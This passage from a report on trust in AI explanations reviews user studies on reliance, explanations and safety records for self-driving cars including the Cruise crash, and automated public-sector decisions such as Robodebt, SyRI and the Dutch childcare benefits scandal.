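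Participants did notice that something was wrong, as their own ratings were on average 27 points away from the low estimates and 15 points away from the accurate ones. People who saw the charts felt that they understood the algorithm better, but they stayed closer to the wrong estimates than people who saw no charts. With accurate estimates, the charts made little difference. The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, though it agrees with the experiments on reviews and loans. Experience as a recruiter, which 40% of the participants had, did not change the results.

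The study also comes close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for warranted trust, in which researchers make a system worse and see whether trust falls. Each participant rated three applicants with accurate estimates and three with low ones, in random order. Average trust was 2.97 on a five-point scale with the accurate estimates and 2.53 with the low ones, so trust depended partly on how good the algorithm was. The drop was about the same for people who saw the charts as for those who didn't, whereas it should have been larger with the charts if explanations made trust more warranted.

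Hunsicker and colleagues used only one kind of chart, and all the errors were large and in the same direction. Smaller errors would probably have been harder to notice, with or without an explanation.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

The charts in the hiring study changed people's ratings of applicants but not their reported trust. In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), 380 people made pricing decisions with an AI system's recommendations. Some participants learned which features had mattered most, some learned what would have changed the recommendation, and some received no explanation. Here too, explanations did not affect trust as measured by a questionnaire. They increased reliance, but only for some decisions, and whether people were raising or lowering a price affected reliance more than explanations did.

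That experiment measured reliance by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. If someone first estimates $100, the AI recommends $140 and the person settles on $110, they have moved a quarter of the way. Reliance can change when questionnaire answers about trust do not, because the two methods measure different things. In Spillner and colleagues' study, reported trust correlated at only 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, so each accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

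The gap may arise because people had already reached the same answer as the system, so agreeing with it required no trust. They may also rely on a system because they have nothing better. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who said they knew little about universities reported less trust in the AI but relied on it as much as everyone else, probably because they doubted their own predictions too.

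A number can also influence people who do not believe it, which psychologists call anchoring. A recruiter who sees an estimate of 20% may think it is far too low and still give the applicant 45%, when she would have given 60% had she not seen the estimate. Hunsicker and colleagues think anchoring may explain why their low estimates affected people's ratings even when they found the estimates unexpected.

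Finally, trust questionnaires usually measure trust in the system as a whole, while each decision concerns a single output. They also combine ratings of different qualities, such as understandability and reliability. In the loan experiment, people who used the dashboard or one of the two simpler chatbots rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but not significantly more reliable. Whether a questionnaire showed an increase in trust would therefore have depended on how much weight it gave to each quality.

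Neither kind of measure can show by itself that trust is well placed. He and colleagues found that people who reported more trust were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but also less likely to keep their own answer when the AI was wrong. As a result, they were not significantly more accurate when they had first disagreed with it. To tell whether trust is well placed, researchers need to know which outputs were right and compare how people treated right and wrong ones.

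### When an error is cheap to detect

Explanations can reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw the path it proposed highlighted on the maze. This path went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

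In the first of five experiments, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", described the same path but did not help compared with no explanation. In a small follow-up experiment, the part of the path beyond the wall was shown in a different colour, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

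Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people check an AI's output when the benefit of checking outweighs the effort. Suppose that a wrong answer loses 10 points and the AI is wrong one time in five, so accepting its answer unchecked loses 2 points on average. People will accept the answer if checking it means solving a large maze, which takes effort worth 5 points, but will check it if they can follow a highlighted path, which takes effort worth only 1 point. Written directions are so tedious to follow that they save almost no effort. In a small maze, finding the way takes effort worth only half a point, so people check the answer with or without an explanation.

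This account also fits the other experiments. Highlighted words in a beer review do not show whether the review is positive, so a careful reader still has to read the rest. SHAP attributions show what influenced a loan prediction, but not whether the applicant will repay. Neither explanation makes it much easier to check whether the AI is right.

The hiring study is harder to explain because its charts contained visible mistakes. But participants had to compare five bars with a CV to find them, and a bar that looked too low showed only that the estimate might be too low, so they still had to decide what a fair estimate would be. By contrast, a path through a wall is obvious and proves that the AI has not found a way out.

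Explanations are therefore most likely to help when people can check them against something they can see. If a program answers a question about a contract and shows the clause it relied on, the user can read the clause and judge whether it supports the answer. Predictions about who will repay a loan or finish a degree are much harder to check this way, because the outcome has not happened yet.

The mazes were also a favourable case, because the researchers made sure every explanation was accurate. In practice, explanations can be unfaithful. Raees and Papangelis point out that a correct output can come with a wrong explanation, and a user who notices the mistake may then reject the output too.

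Checking also becomes less useful as systems improve. If the AI in the maze example were wrong only once in 100 cases, users who accepted its answers unchecked would lose 0.1 points on average, so even a check that took 1 point of effort would not be worthwhile. Users of a very accurate system therefore have little reason to read its explanations, and will tend to miss the rare mistakes the explanations could have revealed.

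## What do drivers and passengers need from a self-driving car?

Unlike a loan officer, who can study an explanation for as long as she likes, someone in a moving car may have only a few seconds. That person's role also affects what an explanation can change.

- A driver who supervises partial automation can brake or take the wheel, but often has only a few seconds to do it.
- A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot drive. She can decide before the ride whether to get in, and during it whether to call for help or get out.
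- An investigator cannot undo a crash, but has months to find the cause and can make the company repair its software or take its cars off the road.

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 28% of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had partial automation. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, operate without human supervision, but only in certain areas and conditions.

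### The driver who has to take over

In the best-known early experiment, *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a simulator with a car that braked by itself when an obstacle appeared. About a second before it braked, some students heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard nothing.

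Drivers who heard only that the car was braking strayed over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing the braking alone makes drivers feel that the car is in charge, so they pay less attention to their own steering. This evidence is weak, because the researchers found no significant differences in the other five measures of driving they compared, which included collisions and speeding.

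Drivers who heard the reason for braking rated the car more highly on a scale that covered intelligence, helpfulness and reliability. Koo and colleagues also report that hearing both messages made drivers more anxious, but this result is hard to interpret. They say that a higher score on their scale of feelings means better feelings, yet the group they describe as feeling worst had the highest score.

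The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* describes a later experiment in which explanations raised trust only if drivers heard them before the car acted. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 35 metres during a spoken message of two and a half seconds. The driver can look where the message directs her, but she has little time to judge whether it is true.

It may be more useful to tell drivers in advance what the car cannot do. Nkusi and colleagues had 45 people supervise a partially automated car in a city simulator on five separate days. For 22 of them, the system handled everything. The other 23 met five announced limits in each drive, such as certain left turns or heavy rain, where the car gave them four seconds' warning to take over. Near the end of the last drive, the system failed without warning in both groups, and the car kept going towards a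 construction barrier. At 30 km/h, it would reach the barrier 5.8 seconds after passing a speed limit sign.

Drivers who had experienced announced limits reacted faster than those who had seen only flawless driving. Four of the 23 crashed or came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, compared with eight of the 22 in the other group. These counts include one crash in the first group and two in the second. The drivers who had experienced limits also trusted the system less, with an average score of 3.21 against 3.54, which is an improvement for drivers who have to supervise the system.

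However, Nkusi and colleagues ran the two groups as separate studies, months apart, and the group with limits already trusted the system less before its first drive. Part of the difference may therefore come from who took part or what they had been told. The warnings also told drivers when the system would stop working but not why, which is information about its reliability rather than an explanation of its decisions.

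The car in both studies also monitored drivers' eyes and warned them when they looked away for five seconds straight, or for a total of ten seconds within half a minute. Some drivers still reacted too late.

### The passenger who can only watch

A passenger has more time than a driver to listen to a car's explanations, but less use for them. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of wrong explanations in *What Did My Car Say?*. They showed 232 people short simulator videos of a self-driving car in situations such as a pedestrian crossing the road in fog. Each person saw nine situations in three versions each. The car drove identically in all three versions, and only its spoken and written explanations differed.

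In one version, the explanation was correct, for example that the car was braking for a pedestrian. In another, the stated action was right but the stated reason was wrong, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. In the last, both were wrong, and the car might say it was merging right when it was slowing down.

| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
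| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

When the explanations were wrong, people thought worse of the driving, even though it had not changed. Their reaction has some basis, because a passenger who is told the car is merging right when it is actually slowing down cannot tell whether the explanation or the driving software is at fault. If a separate program writes the explanations, she may lose trust in a car that drives well.

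Confidence in the car's driving fell by about another half a point when an error suggested danger, because the car would have crashed if it had done what it announced. People were less comfortable relying on the car in situations they considered riskier. At a given level of risk, they were more willing to rely on it when the driving was harder, perhaps because they doubted they could do better. A wrong reason reduced comfort more when the driving was harder but less when the risk was greater, which is difficult to explain.

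Kaufman and colleagues did not include a version without explanations, so their experiment cannot show that correct explanations build more trust than no explanations. The participants were also mostly young and watched videos rather than riding in a car.

In *Information vs situation*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) tested whether more information helps. They showed 206 licensed drivers pictures of two journeys. The car's dashboard displayed either just navigation and speed or everything the car was processing. When another car cut in on a motorway, people with the fuller display trusted the car slightly more. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the fuller display would report more trust about 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

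But on the motorway, the fuller display made no significant difference to how much control people gave the car. It made a significant difference in only one of the six scenes, where the car slowed down on an empty suburban street because of a school hidden behind trees. Explanations are probably most useful to passengers when the car does something odd for a reason they cannot see.

Tanevska and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with less encouraging results. In one, drivers in a simulator considered the car trustworthy no matter how much feedback it gave. In the other, people in high-risk situations trusted the car most when it gave no explanation and least when it gave a detailed one. In low-risk situations, the order was reversed. *When2Talk* (2026) lists perceived risk, timing and correctness among the things that change how people judge a car's explanations.

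People who have thought about riding in self-driving cars often give reasons for trust other than explanations. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one user trusted robotaxis very much because he roughly knew what their software could and could not handle. Other users trusted them less in bad weather or among many pedestrians. The blind and partially sighted people in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) described trusting taxi drivers and strangers as part of daily life, and expected to build trust in a driverless car through experience. They cannot check an explanation against what is happening on the road, but they still want to know what the car is doing.

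A passenger can have good grounds for trusting a self-driving car without any explanation if such cars have a good enough safety record in the conditions of her ride. Baron and Robertson defend this inductive basis for trust, but serious crashes are so rare that establishing such a record takes an enormous number of miles.

### How many miles are enough?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven on American roads.

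Suppose a fleet has a death rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, the fleet has to drive far enough that a death-free run would have had only a 5% chance at that rate:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

The required distance is therefore about 3.0 divided by the death rate. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the 2024 American rate of 1.20, the distance falls to about 250 million miles.

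By the same reasoning, a death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second death would raise it to about 578 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers.

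Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse than human drivers. Robotaxi companies therefore already have much more evidence about injuries than about deaths.

The safety engineer Phil Koopman has called the RAND report dated, because later work has explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that neither the question nor the arithmetic has aged. Ladkin is right about the arithmetic, but it assumes that the death rate stays the same throughout the test. Companies often update their software, and an update could make the cars safer or introduce a new fault, so miles driven with old software are weaker evidence of how safe the cars are now.

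### The robotaxi record

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes the following comparison with human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

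The top row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 58. All the figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency, and calculates the human crash rate from police records in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be about 74%, so the correction explains only part of the reduction.

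The total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the miles driven were not free of deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

This is a company's account of its own product, but outsiders can check much of it because Waymo publishes the data and bases its method on peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has published an independent comparison with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It reports 68% fewer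 crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

The IIHS researchers had to judge which minor crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and counted 64. If they had counted 30 more, the overall reduction would have been 53% instead of 68%. The results also varied between cities, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

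The journalist Andrew Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. The comparison is also of limited use to passengers, because the human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or on their phones. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi wants to know how Waymo compares with a sober professional, and Waymo says nobody has public mileage data for that. The record also combines many versions of the software and comes from cities with hardly any snow.

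Even so, a passenger in one of these cities has good reason to believe that a Waymo is less likely to be in an injury crash than the average human-driven car. She cannot make the same comparison for other robotaxi companies because, as IIHS points out, they do not publish their driverless mileage.

### The Cruise crash

A passenger who relies on a safety record also relies on the company to report its crashes honestly. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost that trust in 2023.

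On the evening of 2 October, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise met officials to discuss the crash. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that Cruise employees had tried to show the full video, in some meetings over a poor internet connection, and had hoped officials would understand what had happened without an explanation. The employees did not tell the officials that the car had dragged the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

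Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

The crash did expose a real fault in the software, so candour alone might not have saved the permits. But engineers were able to find the fault from the car's data, even though the model was opaque. The car had mistaken the collision for a side impact and pulled over, as it was programmed to do in that situation. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour. An interpretable model might have made the cause easier to find, but it would not have made employees tell the regulators about the dragging. Waymo, whose software is no easier to follow, kept carrying passengers in the same city.

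### What companies have to record and report

In the United States, regulators mainly require companies to report crashes. California has required this of companies testing self-driving cars since 2014, and the federal agency has required it nationwide since 2021. Until 2025, companies had to file a report even when a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. They still do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, or whether a human driver was on board for those miles. IIHS argues that the system is therefore not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

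The United Nations sets vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its Regulation No. 171 covers partial automation and requires the car to detect when drivers take their eyes off the road. Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while the driver does something else. These cars must record when the system switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator can use this log to establish whether the driver or the car was in control, but not why the software triggered a particular manoeuvre.

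Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with what went wrong at Cruise by making it a crime for companies to withhold safety information about their self-driving cars or to give false information. Parts of the Act are not yet in force.

### Cars that describe their own reasoning

Some newer driving models generate written reasons along with their driving decisions. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, released in 2025, produces a planned path and a short account of what it has detected and how it will respond. Its developers trained it further to make the path match the account, which suggests that the two do not match automatically.

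A supervising driver has no time to read such text in an emergency. A passenger might want to know why the car has stopped, but Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong explanation would leave her less confident in the car's driving than a correct one. Investigators are likely to benefit most, because they can compare the text with the car's movements and sensor data and find that the model mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, or that the car carried out a different manoeuvre from the one announced.

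A description that matches the sensor data may still not give the model's real reason for acting, as with other written reasoning. If the model writes that it braked for a cyclist, and the cameras do show one, it may still have braked for something else. Investigators can test this by removing the cyclist from the recorded scene and running the model again. If it still brakes, the cyclist was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one.

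## What do citizens need when a public authority uses AI?

Unlike a passenger who distrusts a robotaxi and can take a bus, someone who needs unemployment benefit cannot apply to a different government. Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* that governments can also tax, penalise and imprison people, and have privileged access to sensitive information about them. Because people cannot go elsewhere, an authority has to act within its legal powers, give reasons for its decisions and let people challenge them, and an accurate decision can still fail all three requirements.

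Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines in the Australian state of New South Wales, may take an overdue debt straight from the debtor's bank account, but the law leaves the agency to judge whether to do so in each case. The agency automated the process, and the number of orders to take money this way rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only about 2% of the orders succeeded, but complaints surged because the program took no account of whether a debtor was vulnerable. The state Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, concluded that the power was lawful but that using it with no human judgement was not. Even if everyone affected owed the money, the law still required the agency to consider whether to spare them, and the automated process left out that step.

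### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people affected by automated decisions mainly need a justification, which shows what makes a decision right, rather than an explanation, which shows what caused it. They start from the philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he wants the transfusion service to test him for a disease he may have caught. This explains his donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

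Babic and colleagues think that methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. Justifications avoid this problem because giving one doesn't require looking inside the model. They compare giving a justification to the way an American appeals court reviews a decision. The court asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what actually motivated her. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

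They also describe an explainable system that nobody should trust. A simple program ranks patients for a kidney transplant by sensible medical criteria, but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who reads the rule will trust the program less.

The distinction between explanation and justification works well for many refused benefits. Suppose a housing benefit is open to people who earn less than $400 a week, and an opaque model rejects a woman's application. If the authority tells her that the model gave great weight to her postcode, it has explained the refusal but not justified it, because the law does not mention postcodes. It could justify the refusal by showing her the payslips it holds, which record earnings of $450 a week, even if nobody knows how the model reached its answer. The payslips are also more useful to her, since she can check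 them and appeal if they belong to someone else.

Justifying each decision works less well when the wrong lies in what caused the decision. Suppose the authority uses a model to choose which benefit recipients' incomes to check, and the model picks mostly foreigners. Everyone who loses the benefit earns too much, so the authority can justify each decision. Citizens with the same incomes keep the benefit because nobody checks them. The individual justifications would never reveal this unequal treatment.

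Babic and colleagues partly allow for such cases. They say a justification may concern the process as well as the outcome, and suggest that society may want to keep race out of decisions about kidneys whatever the consequences. They also concede that an appeals court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. But asking whether race or a bribe affected a decision means asking what caused it, so some justifications depend on explanations. Investigators can often find out without following the model's steps, for example by changing only the nationality on thousands of applications and comparing the results. This requires access to the system, which a single applicant does not have.

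Officials can also invent justifications easily where the law gives them wide discretion, because if several outcomes are defensible, they can usually find an argument for the one the computer produced. Babic and colleagues accept that decision-makers can give false justifications, but reply that requiring a justification at least gives others a claim to challenge. They doubt that machines should write the justifications, because facts alone cannot settle which values should come first. Requiring officials to write them would be expensive for agencies that make many decisions, so Babic and colleagues suggest that in less serious cases people might receive a justification only if they request one.

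### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a system popularly known as Robodebt to recover overpaid social security benefits. It used no machine learning, and its central rule was as easy to follow as the SAD PERSONS checklist. The system took a person's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the fortnights they covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the averaged income was higher and the person could not explain the difference, the system treated the report as wrong and calculated a debt.

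Australian benefits, however, depend on what people earn in each fortnight. Whiteford (2021) notes in *Debt by design* that averaging works only for people who earn exactly the same amount every time. In 2018, 51% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, and many people on benefits do casual work.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight to someone with no income and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A shop employs a casual worker all year but has work for her in only 13 of the 26 fortnights. She earns $2,000 in each of those and claims the benefit only in the other 13.

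| | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported her income correctly and was entitled to every payment, but she appears to owe $5,850. Whiteford describes a real case in which a former student learned of a debt of just over $3,200 when the government took her tax refund of about $1,700 as repayment. After she went to court, the benefits agency asked her employers for information and reduced the debt to $1.48.

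The agency could have asked the employers at the start, as it had done before Robodebt. Under Australian law the government has to prove that a debt exists, but Robodebt in effect made people prove that it didn't. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that people often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. The court declared that a debt was invalid if the government had based it on averaged tax data without other evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

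By then the government had admitted that it had no proper legal basis for such debts. It had demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the government's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

A better explanation would have helped some people. Whiteford criticises the lack of transparency about averaging, and the casual worker would have spotted the mistake at once if her letter had stated that the agency assumed she earned $1,000 every fortnight. So even when a rule is simple enough for anyone to follow, the people it affects may not know that an agency is using it. But an explanation would not have helped her find her old payslips or made the debt lawful.

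The government also continued after others pointed out the error. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question, and kept using averaging for another two and a half years. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), it had also received legal advice that the method was unlawful.

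In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known this. The Royal Commission later found more evidence, and in June 2026 the court replaced the original $112 million settlement with one that pays a further $475 million in compensation. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone affected, because the court accepted that many deaths were connected with the scheme. The scheme was meant to save $1.7 billion, but SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

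The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a case similar to Robodebt, involving a related method called income apportionment. When it was unclear exactly when someone had earned income, the benefits agency spread the earnings over two or more fortnights. This method was also simple, and the agency used it in situations where the law did not permit it.

### Secrecy in the Dutch welfare system

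In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) let public bodies combine their records on matters such as work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing. It then produced reports on people whom investigators might want to check for fraud. People could not understand the system's rules because the authorities kept them secret. The authorities used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods and did not automatically tell people that it had flagged them.

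Several civil society groups took the Dutch state to court over SyRI. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind the system violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the judges could not check the state's account of how the system worked or determine whether it discriminated against people in poor areas.

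The court did not find that SyRI was inaccurate, but the state had given outsiders no way to check how well it detected fraud. A good track record could have answered doubts about accuracy, as Baron and the reliabilists would expect, but only if outsiders could inspect it. Even then, it would not have shown whether the state had a good enough reason to search through so many people's data.

The state's main argument for secrecy was that fraudsters would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. This worry is reasonable for some indicators, such as a pattern of suspicious transactions, but less so for age or birthplace, which people cannot easily change. The state could also have shown the model in confidence to judges or independent experts, who could have checked it without helping fraudsters.

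In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over more than a decade and ordered many of them to repay large sums. From 2013 it scored applications for risk with a model trained on past cases, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

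Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how secrecy affected both officials and parents. Officials who reviewed high-risk applications did not learn why the model had given an application a high score, so they had little to check the score against. Parents did not know what they had supposedly done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages that the authority had almost entirely blacked out. An innocent parent cannot correct a mistake if she does not know which of her papers the authority doubts.

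But explaining the scores would not have been enough. The tax authority demanded back a whole year's benefit for small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid parental contribution. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019. Even if a parent had been told clearly why she owed €20,000, the demand would still have been far out of proportion to her error. The authority had the courts' support, but it lacked a justification in Babic and colleagues' sense, which is moral as well as legal.

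### Do explanations change what citizens think?

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) distinguishes access, which lets outsiders inspect an algorithm, from an explanation of why it produced a particular result. People often call both transparency. He tested both in survey experiments with two imagined decisions: a refused visa, where an official has little freedom, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where an official has a lot.

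Explanations increased people's trust more than access did. They raised trust in the algorithm and, to some extent, in the official who used it, though the effects differed between the two decisions. Access probably matters less to most people because they cannot read code and may not know anyone who will read it for them. But the judges in the SyRI case lacked access, and an expert would need it to discover that a model relied on nationality. Explanations can therefore do more to increase citizens' trust even when access would do more to show whether that trust is justified.

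General assurances seem to have even less effect. In *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?* (2023), Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues told participants in two online survey experiments about measures to make government AI projects ethical, including legal compliance, limits on data collection, protection against discrimination, technical robustness and human involvement in decisions. This information had little or no effect on trust in the projects or support for them. Participants' existing trust in government, trust in AI and privacy concerns predicted their answers much better.

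These findings are compatible. An explanation of a refused visa gives the applicant something specific to assess, while a promise that a project respects the law is only as believable as the government that makes it. It may be sensible for citizens to ignore such promises. If Australian ministers had promised that Robodebt complied with the law, people who believed them would have been wrong. Kleizen and colleagues' result also concerns brief information in a survey, so it does not show that the measures are useless or that years of good conduct would fail to build trust.

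Neither experiment can show whether the added trust was justified, because the decisions were imaginary and no real system performed well or badly. Participants also had no visa or benefit to lose.

Smith and colleagues studied a real system instead. After the criticism of its automatic seizures, Revenue NSW introduced a machine-learning model in 2018 to identify debtors who might be vulnerable. It uses more than 20 facts, such as age, address, type of offence and amount owed, to estimate how closely a person resembles people the agency already knows to be vulnerable. If the model flags someone, the agency exempts them from automatic seizure. A case worker contacts them and decides whether to offer an alternative to payment, such as a drug rehabilitation programme.

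The state government later named the system as a model of trustworthy AI, although it appeared soon after Robodebt and was also used for debt collection, which is unpopular. Smith and colleagues attribute its acceptance to six approaches, including concern for the people affected, candour, rigorous testing and leaving decisions to humans. They relied on interviews and documents and chose the case because it had gone well, so they cannot show which of the six led to its acceptance. They interviewed people who built, ran and oversaw the system and people who represent affected citizens, which is weaker evidence about what the debtors themselves thought.

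The model's purpose probably helped too, since people can reasonably accept less explanation from a system whose possible effects on them are mostly good. If it wrongly flags someone as vulnerable, a case worker makes an unnecessary call, whereas an error by Robodebt meant that someone received a demand for thousands of dollars. A vulnerable person whom the model misses can still lose money, but the agency also leaves a minimum balance in every account.

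### Officials who take advice from an algorithm

Both Revenue NSW and the Dutch tax authority had officials review their models' output, but such reviews protect citizens only if officials notice mistakes. Marijn Janssen and colleagues tested whether people do in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020). Participants made government decisions in a series of scenarios, either without advice, with advice from explicit "if this, then that" business rules, or with advice from a machine-learning model. Some of the advice they received was wrong.

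Overall, people made more correct decisions with an algorithm than without one. Explainable advice helped experienced participants detect wrong suggestions, but even they missed some. These results are more encouraging than those of the loan experiment by He and colleagues, in which explanations made people accept more wrong answers. One possible reason is that officials can check a written rule against the regulation it is supposed to follow.

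*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The experiments found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, however, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from a human or an algorithm.

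The third experiment, the only one with civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal. The second result is worrying for any system that relies on human review, because an official whose prejudice matches a model's bias will see nothing to correct.

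### What the law requires authorities to explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to public authorities as well as companies. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It was unclear for years how much information that meant, until the Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22).

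An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet was unfavourable. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at its assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

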